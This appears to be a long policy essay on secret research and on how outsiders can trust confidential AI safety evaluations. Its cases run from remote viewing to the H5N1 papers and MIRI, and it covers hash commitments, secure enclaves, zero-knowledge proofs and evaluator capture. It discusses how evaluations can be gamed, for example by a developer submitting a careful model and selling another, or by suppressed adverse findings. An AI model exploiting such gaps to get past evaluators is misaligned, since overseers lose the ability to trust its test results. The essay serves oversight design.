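Remote viewing is the supposed ability to describe places one has never visited. The CIA funded research on it from 1972 to 1977, partly out of fear that the Soviets were ahead. Defence intelligence agencies continued the work until 1995. The research cost $20 million, according to UC Davis' *'Psychic Spying' Research Produces Credible Evidence*.

In most of the later experiments, a computer picked a photograph from *National Geographic* and the viewer tried to describe it without seeing it. A judge who didn't know which photograph was correct then ranked it and four decoys by how well they matched the description. The correct photograph would come first one time in five by chance.

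In 1995 the CIA hired the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit research organisation, to evaluate the remote viewing programme. Its report, *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995), relied on two main reviewers with opposing views. Jessica Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Davis, was sympathetic to paranormal explanations, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, was sceptical. Utts was not fully independent, because she had worked on the project in 1987 and 1988 and had written papers with its director.

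Utts and Hyman both thought that the early experiments were poor, that the later ones were much better, and that viewers in the later ones had done too well for luck to explain. Utts concluded that psychic ability had been "scientifically proven" and that researchers should now study how it worked. Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, replied that an unexplained statistical result is not evidence of any particular cause. For example, one person had judged all the later remote-viewing experiments and knew how the experienced viewers tended to respond. Both reviewers wanted to see whether the results would hold up with independent judges, a check that would have taken little effort but had still not been done after two decades.

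Hyman blamed secrecy for much of this. Almost none of the reports had gone through peer review until the last year or so, and other laboratories could not repeat promising experiments or find flaws in the methods. He wrote that "the findings of a single laboratory count for nothing" until others can reproduce them. The programme's sponsors also kept adding questions, which spread the research too thin. Hyman counted only ten adequate experiments from the $20 million spent on the programme.

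Secrecy was not the only problem with the remote viewing programme, because some experts did review the research. *Summary and Critical Evaluation of Research in Remote Viewing* (Snyder and Snyder, 1979), written under a government contract, examined published and unpublished work and suggested ways to improve the experiments. In 1988 a National Research Council panel reviewed the unclassified research and found little or no support for remote viewing. Neither review ended the programme. Even experts with full access can have no effect if the sponsor doesn't have to respond to them.

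The intelligence agencies that used the viewers also demanded little of them. The service was free, and the agencies told the evaluators that their problems were very hard and that they were "grasping at straws". One agency sent a staff member to a secret location, asked the viewers to describe it, and let the same person score their answers. If a viewer mentioned water nearby, someone who had been there could usually think of some. The agency's staff admitted that a scorer who hadn't seen the place would have given lower scores.

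The evaluators found no case in which anyone had used a viewer's information to guide an intelligence operation. They recommended ending the work, and the government ended it.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 research was unrestricted at first. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately found mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads in people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. Nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread this way among mammals, so the finding was a useful warning, but the details might have helped someone make a pandemic virus.

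In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, unanimously recommended publishing the papers without the details. It expected legitimate scientists and health officials to get the full versions. In December, officials said they would try to set up a secure system to share them.

They failed, largely because of export controls, as WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains. These laws restrict sending information abroad if it could help make weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only if the researchers share it freely. Fouchier and Kawaoka lost the exemption when they reluctantly agreed to withhold their methods, so they couldn't freely send the papers to foreign colleagues. When the board met again in March 2012, the foreign experts attending needed export licences from both governments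 to read the revised papers, and had to return their paper copies afterward.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said officials had told members that "various legal and security impediments" ruled out sharing with only some people. The board therefore had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought neither paper described a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. They had also seen new evidence that knowing about the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. The minority thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be both, and that health officials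 would be slow to benefit.

It is hard to know how much the legal problem mattered. The board's written reasons are mostly scientific, and the authors had changed their papers since the first vote. But one member said the board would have preferred to stick with redaction, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. Another member, Michael Osterholm, accused the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of slanting the March meeting's agenda, which the agency denied, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*.

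The US government accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, but Fouchier's had to wait for the Dutch export authorities and came out in June. Philip Campbell, *Nature*'s editor, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) that he didn't think anyone knew what to do "the next time this happens." The whole board, including the minority, had urged the government to build a secure way to share such findings.

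No one is publicly known to have used the papers to make a weapon. This is weak evidence that full publication was right, because the board was worried about a rare disaster and the papers will remain available indefinitely.

### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, studied the mathematics of AI alignment, which means getting advanced AI to pursue the goals people intend. Although no government required it to, MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them.

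MIRI withheld research partly because work on alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Nate Soares, its director, compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, so a discovery of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory didn't let anyone build an image classifier at first, but it later became central to machine learning. Soares didn't think MIRI could tell in advance which kind of discovery it was making, so he concluded that it should wait before publishing.

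The other reasons were about getting work done. Researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas that might be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would get out. They would also spend less time explaining half-formed ideas to people who, in Soares's view, got little from the explanations. The evidence that closed rooms helped them think is their own impression, which is weak evidence.

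MIRI expected restricting its research to have "substantial" drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit people, raise money and get outside criticism. It would also be less useful to other researchers, who might waste time rediscovering what it already knew. Even supporters could find its work hard to value. Anna Salamon, a board member, said that without the idea of "deconfusion" (learning to think clearly about a muddled subject), MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". MIRI also had few natural rivals to test its work. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a guide for donors, described its research as mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce.

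Two years later Soares reported that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he described it as an attempt to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than today's machine learning. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

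He doesn't list secrecy as a possible cause. It could have contributed to the first or the third, since outside critics might have spotted bad execution or a flaw in the theory. But the project was speculative, and most speculative projects fail even when the research is public.

MIRI had little of the expected trouble with funding. It spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy alone. The loss to other researchers may be more serious, because the 2020 update describes the failed approach only in general terms. Another group could spend years on a similar idea without knowing what went wrong.

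### How far four cases can be trusted

All four cases are known because somebody complained, declassified the files or chose to write about them, and such projects may not be typical. Suppose 20 of 100 secret projects fail. If half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes become public, people will hear about 10 failures and 8 successes, and secret research will appear to fail 56% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. If officials instead hide 95% of the failures and publicize 30% of the successes, people will hear about 1 failure and 24 successes, and the apparent failure rate will be 4%.

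Some successes of restricted research do become public, but decades late. Mathematicians at GCHQ invented the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics did, and the agency didn't tell the public until 1997. They did correct work in secret, but nearly everyone who uses public-key cryptography got it from the academics.

Open research also goes wrong, sometimes for a long time. Hyman describes a century of psychic research, much of it published, in which each generation claimed solid proof and the next found flaws in it and rejected it. But unlike with restricted research, outsiders could try to repeat the published experiments. Several scientists failed to reproduce the famous card-guessing results of the 1930s, and Hyman thinks these failures did the most to turn scientists against the field.

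A fair comparison would start with a list of secret and open projects drawn up before anyone knew how the projects would turn out. They would need to be similar in subject, budget and difficulty, because governments may give secret programmes unusually hard or strange problems. Someone would have to define failure in advance, then record how long each error lasted and who found it. The comparison should also count any harm that secrecy prevented, which is very hard to measure.

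It would take a lot of projects. If 20% of open projects fail and 30% of secret ones do, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

projects of each kind. Only an organisation with cleared staff and access to many agencies could attempt this. The GAO might manage it, and it has a way to publish the results. For its X-ray laser report, it gave a member of Congress a classified briefing and then published a version with general descriptions in brackets where the secret details had been.

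### Access, dissent and sharing

Even without such a study, the cases suggest looking at access to rival experts. The bird flu board had the best access. Its members came from outside the two laboratories, read both papers in full and questioned the authors. By contrast, the laser's most obvious outside critics had helped write its plan, the later remote-viewing experiments depended on one judge, and MIRI had chosen to accept less outside criticism.

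The six members who lost the vote on Fouchier's paper also had a much better way to disagree than Woodruff did. Their reasons appear in the same document as the majority's, so anyone can still compare the two arguments. Woodruff had to send his objections through a director who preferred not to put them in writing, and many became public only because of a personnel dispute. A dissenter in a secret programme must be able to send written objections to the people who received the original claim, without permission from the manager who made or defended it.

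MIRI's experience suggests that outside pressure isn't always needed to end a research project. Its leaders largely gave up on their favourite project after about three years, while the remote-viewing programme lasted more than 20. MIRI's leaders believed they were working to a deadline and wanted results they could use. The remote-viewing programme's customers got the service free, so they had much less reason to end it.

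The bird flu case also shows why researchers should plan how to share restricted results before they have any. The board recommended limited sharing before learning that the law made it impractical. Researchers who withhold a dangerous AI finding could run into the same problem. The US government told Britain about the December cryptography discovery through classified channels, but a foreign university mathematician without a clearance can't use those. A company that wants that mathematician to check a proof may need an export licence, a secure place to read it and an agreement on what the mathematician may say afterwards. Arranging these could take months.

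## Why should outsiders believe a result they cannot see?

Suppose a government institute tests a model, keeps its report secret and announces only that the model is safe. A reader who had put the chance that the model is dangerous at 20% must now decide how far to lower it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the remaining risk is

0.2 × d ÷ (0.2 × d + 0.8 × s)

where d is the share of dangerous models that the institute calls safe, and s is the share of safe models that it calls safe. An honest institute with good tests might call 10% of dangerous models safe and 95% of safe ones. Now suppose that somebody with power over the institute leans on it, and half of its adverse findings turn into "safe".

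| Institute | Dangerous models it calls safe | Safe models it calls safe | Risk after it announces "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 95% | 2.6% |
| Pressure reverses half of its adverse findings | 55% | 97.5% | 12% |
| Always says "safe" | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Outsiders usually don't know which of these institutes they are dealing with. A reader who thinks there is an 80% chance that the institute is honest and a 20% chance that it always says "safe" should still see a risk of about 7% after a "safe" result. Perfect tests would lower that only to about 5%, because most of the remaining risk comes from doubt about the institute.

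Bad news is easier to believe. In this example, an announcement that the model is dangerous raises the reader's estimate to 82% whether it comes from the honest institute or the pressured one, because the pressure never turns a good result into a bad one. That wouldn't hold for a government's report on a foreign competitor's model, where the pressure may be to find danger.

### When silence means something

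An institute under pressure may also say nothing. Suppose it publishes every favourable result within a month and suppresses every adverse one. If readers know that it tested the model and expect a verdict, they should treat a month of silence as a verdict of "dangerous" and again move to 82%. Economists similarly argue that buyers assume the worst when a seller could easily prove that the goods are sound but doesn't.

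The argument fails if the institute is usually silent. If it publishes only one in ten of its favourable results, and still no adverse ones, silence raises the reader's estimate of the risk only from 20% to about 21%. Ordinary delays also weaken the argument: if one favourable report in five is late for innocent reasons, a missed deadline raises the estimate to 49% instead of 82%.

Before the halt of June 2026, CAISI had already gone a year without publishing a report on an American model, so outsiders could learn almost nothing from the lack of one afterwards. The British institute has done more to make outsiders expect its reports. According to CEPA, a think tank, it published an evaluation of Mythos within a week of Anthropic deciding that the model was too dangerous to release. If it did this for every major model, people would notice a missing evaluation.

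An institute that can't publish its findings could still promise to publish a short notice within, say, 60 days of every test, even if it can say only that it tested the model and is withholding the result. The promise would have to cover every model, because otherwise officials could leave out those with awkward results.

### Sealing a report before anyone can read it

An institute can also prove later that it didn't rewrite a secret report. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any document into a short string of characters, like a fingerprint. Changing one comma changes the whole string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two documents that share one. The procedure is called a hash commitment:

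1. **Commit.** The institute attaches a long random number to the report, computes the hash of the two together, and publishes the hash.
2. **Store.** It keeps the exact file and the random number. Other people keep copies of the hash, so that the institute can't quietly replace it.
3. **Reveal.** When the secret is no longer dangerous, the institute releases the report and the number.
4. **Check.** Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the published one.

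The random number stops people from guessing the sealed result. Suppose the institute that tested Heron, the invented model, sealed only the model's score out of 60. Anyone could hash all 61 possible scores in an instant and see which one matched the published hash. With a long random number attached to the score before hashing, they would have to guess that number too.

Anthropic does something like this with software flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, and that over 99% of all the flaws it had found were still unpatched. They admitted that withholding the details made some of their claims "difficult to verify", so they published hashes of several of the flaws and exploits. They promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days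 of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

Anthropic now keeps a public ledger, which it says held 7,349 hashes on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Each hash is computed from a document with a fixed layout, because a stray space would prevent a match. The document gives the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and its severity ratings at the time. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, and to mark an entry as withdrawn if it withdraws the finding.

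That promise matters because an institute could seal one report that calls a model safe and another that calls it dangerous, then reveal whichever turned out to be right. Readers can catch this only if they can see how many commitments the institute never opened.

A weakness of the ledger is that the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. Someone who wants to prove when Anthropic knew of a flaw therefore needs an independent copy of the ledger from that day. An institute could avoid the problem by immediately sending each new hash to a newspaper or a foreign partner.

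A commitment proves only that the text of a report is unchanged, so a dishonest evaluator can still seal a false report. But the evaluator can't later adjust the report to fit what happened, and a cleared reviewer can confirm, without anything being declassified, that the secret document is the one the institute sealed.

### Fixing the test in advance

Commitments are more useful if the evaluator also makes one before the test. Medical researchers register a drug trial in advance, stating whom they will treat and what they will measure, so that they can't search the results afterwards for something that improved. An AI evaluator could register its tasks, tools, number of attempts and danger threshold.

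Suppose an evaluator can score a test in five reasonable ways, and each way misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent and the evaluator reports whichever score makes the model look safest, it will call a dangerous model safe 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). In the opening calculation, this would raise the chance that a model called safe is dangerous from 2.6% to about 9%, even though nobody has faked a number. In practice the five scores would tend to agree, so the increase would be smaller.

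The evaluator can publish a harmless plan in full. If the plan is secret, it can publish a cryptographic hash instead, which commits it to the plan without revealing it. The NSA, for example, could publish a hash of its classified threshold for covered frontier models, and a new hash whenever it changed the threshold. Developers still wouldn't know the threshold, but an inspector with a clearance could check that officials hadn't changed it to catch one company or spare another.

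Registration doesn't prevent bad tests, because an evaluator who wants a reassuring answer can register easy questions or a threshold that no model will reach. Testers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, such as a tool breaking halfway through, so they should be able to amend it as long as they date and explain the change.

### Running secret questions on a secret model

Readers may also doubt a score because the developer could have seen the questions. Normally, either the evaluator sends the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them, or the developer hands over the model, which the evaluator could leak.

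A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that hides what it is doing even from the computer's owner. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip also signs a hash of the software the enclave is running. The developer and the evaluator each check that hash against the software they agreed on, then send in the model and the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

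OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with the British institute and Anthropic. As stand-ins for secret assets, they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public set of biology questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial didn't reach the main goal of protecting real secrets on both sides.

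In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners tested the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a way that meant Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. AVERI, which works on AI auditing, used reserve questions that the industry group MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute used private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the protection added less than 5% to the computing work.

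The pilot is impressive, but it still requires outsiders to trust Google a lot. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, and here the cloud provider was also the developer under test. Google's services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Some of the code was proprietary to Google and nobody outside the company could inspect it, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Trask and colleagues disclose these problems and plan to address them. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would be a good start.

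They also give no scores, so the public learned that the method works but not how the model performed. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so an outsider who doubts AVERI is no better off. Enclaves make it harder for a developer to cheat on the test, but they do little to stop an evaluator from changing the verdict under pressure.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect double-blind evaluation to matter most for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or those run by governments. That is plausible, but an agency would need approval to put classified questions on the machine running the test. The largest models also need many linked chips, a setup that wasn't part of the pilot.

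### Publishing the score automatically

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of the grading problem by having the enclave grade the answers as well. The enclave then signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the grading code, and publishes the statement in a public log. Nobody can change the score on its way out of the enclave. Customers can later use the model through another enclave, which confirms that it is the model that passed. Most evaluations lack this check, so a developer could submit a careful model for testing and sell a different one.

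The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a shrunken version of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, on an ordinary processor and produced 1.8 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues report that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip, but that figure uses the price of the processor without an enclave. By their own prices, the full difference is about 48 times, mostly because of the choice of processor. They think a version on graphics chips with built-in enclaves could probably cost as little as five times normal use, and the Google pilot suggests it may cost even less.

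Everyone still has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Running the audit on two manufacturers' enclaves lets readers choose which manufacturer to trust, but it also doubles the number of places where the secrets can leak.

### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It can convince people of a calculation's result without revealing the private numbers that went into it. To prove a model's answer, the developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. The developer then writes the model's computation as a huge set of equations and must pass random checks on them that a cheat would almost certainly fail. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to package such proofs into a certificate that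 a model with secret weights achieved a stated score on public questions.

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes much longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are built for short, low-precision numbers, while many proofs use numbers about 256 bits long and must account for every intermediate step. One system needs almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

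Costs are falling quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model of that size. A year later Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that producing an answer with a proof costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model normally. A safety test that normally costs $1,000 would therefore cost up to $95,000 with proofs. A government could afford this for an important test, but it would be too expensive for every answer to every customer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify that developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

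Google has used a zero-knowledge proof to back up a dangerous result. In March 2026 its researchers announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that they withheld the circuit designs and published a proof that would let others verify their claims.

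Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure, without having a better circuit. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the company exploited bugs in Google's proof software. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stood. But for those two weeks, anyone who accepted Google's proof was also trusting a seriously flawed program. A proof of a safety score would need the same hostile inspection before people relied on it.

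Outsiders reproduced and improved Google's secret circuits within about two months, according to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, wrote that "we didn’t expect the proofs to survive the year", because the circuits use the same building blocks as many others, and an improvement to one tends to spread. The reproduction gave outsiders better evidence for Google's claim than the proof did.

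The December cryptography findings might allow a simpler demonstration. If the attack works in practice, outside cryptographers could create a key and ask OpenAI or Anthropic to break it. A correct answer would show that the lab has a working attack and reveal very little about how the attack works. If the attack is still too slow for real keys, the lab could break a shorter key that nobody else can break. But either test would reveal which algorithm is affected, and OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen not to disclose that.

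For now, outsiders can look at what the companies do. Constantin reports that both plan to move their own systems to new cryptography by mid-2027. Moving costs money, so the plan is evidence that they believe their own warning. The evidence is weak, because the government wants everyone to move anyway.

### Pools, counts and release dates

Institutions can earn some trust without cryptography. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from many models without naming the companies. A developer has less reason to pressure the institute over a finding that customers can't trace to the developer, and may allow tests it would otherwise refuse.

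However, pooling can hide the result that matters most. If nine models refuse 95% of dangerous requests and a tenth refuses 30%, the average is 88.5%, which sounds tolerable. The institute should therefore publish the worst score alongside the average. It also needs a large enough pool, because if there are only two companies, each can work out the other's result from the average and its own.

A count of tests and adverse findings tells readers more about the evaluator than about any one model. Suppose a reader thinks one model in five is dangerous. An honest institute with the error rates above would then return an adverse finding in 22% of its tests, or about nine in 40. If it reported none in 40, the reader should be very suspicious, because that would happen by chance only about once in 20,000 times. If it reported four, the reader should still have some doubt, because an honest institute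 would report four or fewer only about 4% of the time. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so the number of adverse findings would have been informative.

The reader might be wrong about how many models are dangerous, and an institute can pad the total with easy tests. The institute should define "adverse finding" in advance and count models rather than test runs.

Anthropic's flaw-finding programme publishes unusually full counts. By 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The firms work for Anthropic and reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, so the rate for the rest could be lower. Anthropic also reported 3,225 findings directly to the software's maintainers, and warns that these may include false alarms. Three of its published totals fell in November, mostly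 because it had found many duplicates and stopped counting them. Anthropic's explanation of the change makes the remaining figures somewhat easier to believe.

A fixed release date helps because the author of a secret report then expects outsiders to read it one day. The usual American limits of 10 or 25 years are much too long, because by then the model will be obsolete and the officials who approved the report may have retired. Executive Order 13526 lets officials tie declassification to an event instead, such as the model being withdrawn or the flaw being fixed. Nuclear weapon data has no automatic expiry.

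An institute could schedule a review of each report for two years after the test and publish the review date along with the report's hash. Officials may decide at the review that the report is still too dangerous to release. They should then have to publish that decision and a new review date, so that outsiders can at least count the extensions.

### A record that others can score

Over time, readers can judge an evaluator by what happens to the models it called safe. Suppose it has cleared 20 models and none has turned out to be dangerous. If the evaluator is honest and each model carried the 2.6% risk from the opening example, the chance of this record is 59%. If it hid half of its adverse findings and each model carried a 12% risk, the chance is 7%. The clean record is therefore about eight times as likely if the evaluator is honest.

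This assumes that every dangerous model eventually causes visible trouble. If only half of them do, the clean record favours honesty by less than three to one. A new institute has no record. A good record can also hide a change of leadership or policy that makes later verdicts less reliable.

Evaluators could build a track record faster by making forecasts with numbers and deadlines. In December the US government said it saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from the cryptographic weaknesses, a statement that would be hard to prove wrong. Anyone could score a forecast that gave a 5% chance of somebody outside the two labs publishing a working attack before July 2027. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 5% forecast would score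 0.0025 if nobody published an attack and 0.9025 if somebody did, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If a forecast would itself reveal sensitive information, the evaluator can publish only a hash of it until the deadline. The evaluator has to reveal all of its forecasts, including the embarrassing ones, because its average score is meaningless if any are left out.

Warnings are harder to score than reassurances. If an evaluator warns that a model could shut down a power grid and the developer then withholds it, the grid stays on whether or not the warning was right. The evaluator can make the forecast conditional on release, but nobody can score it without a release. The evaluator can also forecast something related that people can observe, such as how soon an open-weight model will pass the same test. Many such forecasts would show whether the evaluator's technical judgement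 is good, but not whether it would stay honest when a powerful company or official wanted a different answer.

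## How can the evaluator be kept independent of those who fund it?

An evaluator that reports honestly can lose its budget, its director or its access to the next model. Capture happens when its findings shift to suit the people who control those things.

Some influence on an evaluator is legitimate. A developer that points out a broken test tool is improving the result, and a government may reasonably tell its testers to study cyberattacks before job losses. CAISI is captured if, given the same test results, it would have written a milder report about a company the White House liked or a harsher one about a company the White House disliked.

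An evaluator can face pressure from several sources. Whoever sets its budget can cut it. Whoever appoints the director can choose someone pliable or dismiss someone who resists, and whoever the director reports to can ask for changes before anyone else sees a draft. A company can withhold its next model from the evaluator. Testers may go easy on a firm they used to work for or hope to join. A private donor can decide which dangers get studied. An evaluator that knows what its funder wants can also soften its wording without being asked.

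Secrecy hides most of a funder's influence on an evaluator. When an evaluator publishes its evidence, a rival or a journalist may notice that the summary is milder than the data. If the report is secret, the people who can make that comparison usually work for the same officials as the evaluator or have signed an agreement with the same company. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs that are hard to interpret, such as a director leaving suddenly.

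### Three leaders in a few months

There have been several such signs at CAISI. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward the company. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after a few months. ABC News reported that Fall resigned, but a letter from Representative Ro Khanna, released by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, cites public reporting that the White House ousted him too. The head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director since then.

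A fair objection to Burns was that he would have overseen tests of models made by his former employer, Anthropic, and by its competitors. The usual remedy is for the director to stay out of decisions about the former employer, but that would have been awkward because Anthropic made some of the most important models. It is more worrying if the administration removed him because it was quarrelling with Anthropic, since his successors would then know that their jobs depend on how the president feels about a particular company. The dismissal alone doesn't show which motive mattered, because either could have led to it.

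In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House will politicize decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that findings will be altered or muted to please the industry. Others say that working closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

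CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence when the government took Mythos and Fable off the market, and an independent evaluator isn't much use if nobody listens to it. But Congress could help the center get a hearing without making it take instructions. It could give the director the right to send findings straight to the National Security Council, while leaving the staff, the budget and the drafts with the Commerce Department. An informal arrangement is worse than a formal one because no document defines what the White House may ask for, so nobody can show that it asked for too much.

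The center's budget is modest. In 2026, about two-thirds of it is a yearly appropriation, which Congress could cut, and the rest is a temporary loan from a federal technology fund. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The request may be sincere, since a competent federal tester could spare the company from dealing with many state testers. Still, a tester is in a slightly uncomfortable position when a company it tests lobbies for its budget.

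### What a company can refuse

When testing agreements are voluntary, a company can restrict an evaluator's work without legal penalty. It can decline to sign, or sign and then hand over its model late. It can provide the customer version but withhold the one without safeguards. It can let testers query the model but not examine its weights, and it can refuse to explain how it trained the model or to allow a second round of tests.

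Companies have used their freedom to withhold models from government testers until after release. In April 2024, about five months after the leading labs promised to let governments test their models, Politico reported that most of them had not given the British institute access before release. Access later improved, but Google told Time in 2025 that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it publicly.

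An evaluator has a reason to soften its reports when the developers it evaluates can withdraw. CAISI has agreements with five of the leading American developers. If a harsh report led one of them to withdraw, CAISI would lose access to a large part of the industry. Its staff could sincerely tell themselves that a gentler report was necessary to keep the access they would need to catch something worse next year.

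A coalition complained in a September letter to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow." The coalition, whose letter was published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), wants Congress to make independent audits compulsory. This would remove most of the companies' power over access, though a company forced to admit testers can still be slow and unhelpful.

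### Who pays a private auditor?

Compulsory audits can leave evaluators dependent on the labs that pay them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress would also let labs pay their evaluators, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report an imminent danger to it within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

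The condition on payment stops a lab from offering a bonus for a good report. It doesn't stop the lab from hiring someone else next year. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from one lab and normally has a 90% chance of keeping the contract each year. It can expect nine more years of fees:

0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9

If a damning report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 60%, and later renewals return to normal, the auditor can expect 0.6 × (1 + 9) = 6 more years of fees, down from 9. The honest report costs it three years of fees, or $6 million, even though nobody broke the rule.

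There is good experimental evidence that changing who hires and pays the auditor helps. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their emissions. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Technicians re-measured some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the regulator combined these changes, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It would also be harder to repeat a secret AI test than to re-measure a factory's emissions. Even so, the result is encouraging because a government could copy nearly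 all of the scheme.

A government could also do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors from scratch. But under the framework it discusses, a developer could release a model if CAISI missed the deadline, so a president who wanted weak testing could keep CAISI short of staff.

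### Staff who know both sides

Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them learned at the companies that make them. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before joining CAISI's predecessor, as did Jade Leung before becoming the British institute's technology chief. A rule against hiring such people would protect an institute's independence but make it much less competent.

Federal conflict-of-interest law is a reasonable compromise. It generally makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, or those of a company in which they own shares or with which they are negotiating a job. After they leave, they may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled themselves. But they may still take a job at that company, and the law can't stop officials from being lenient with several companies in the hope that one will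 later offer them a job.

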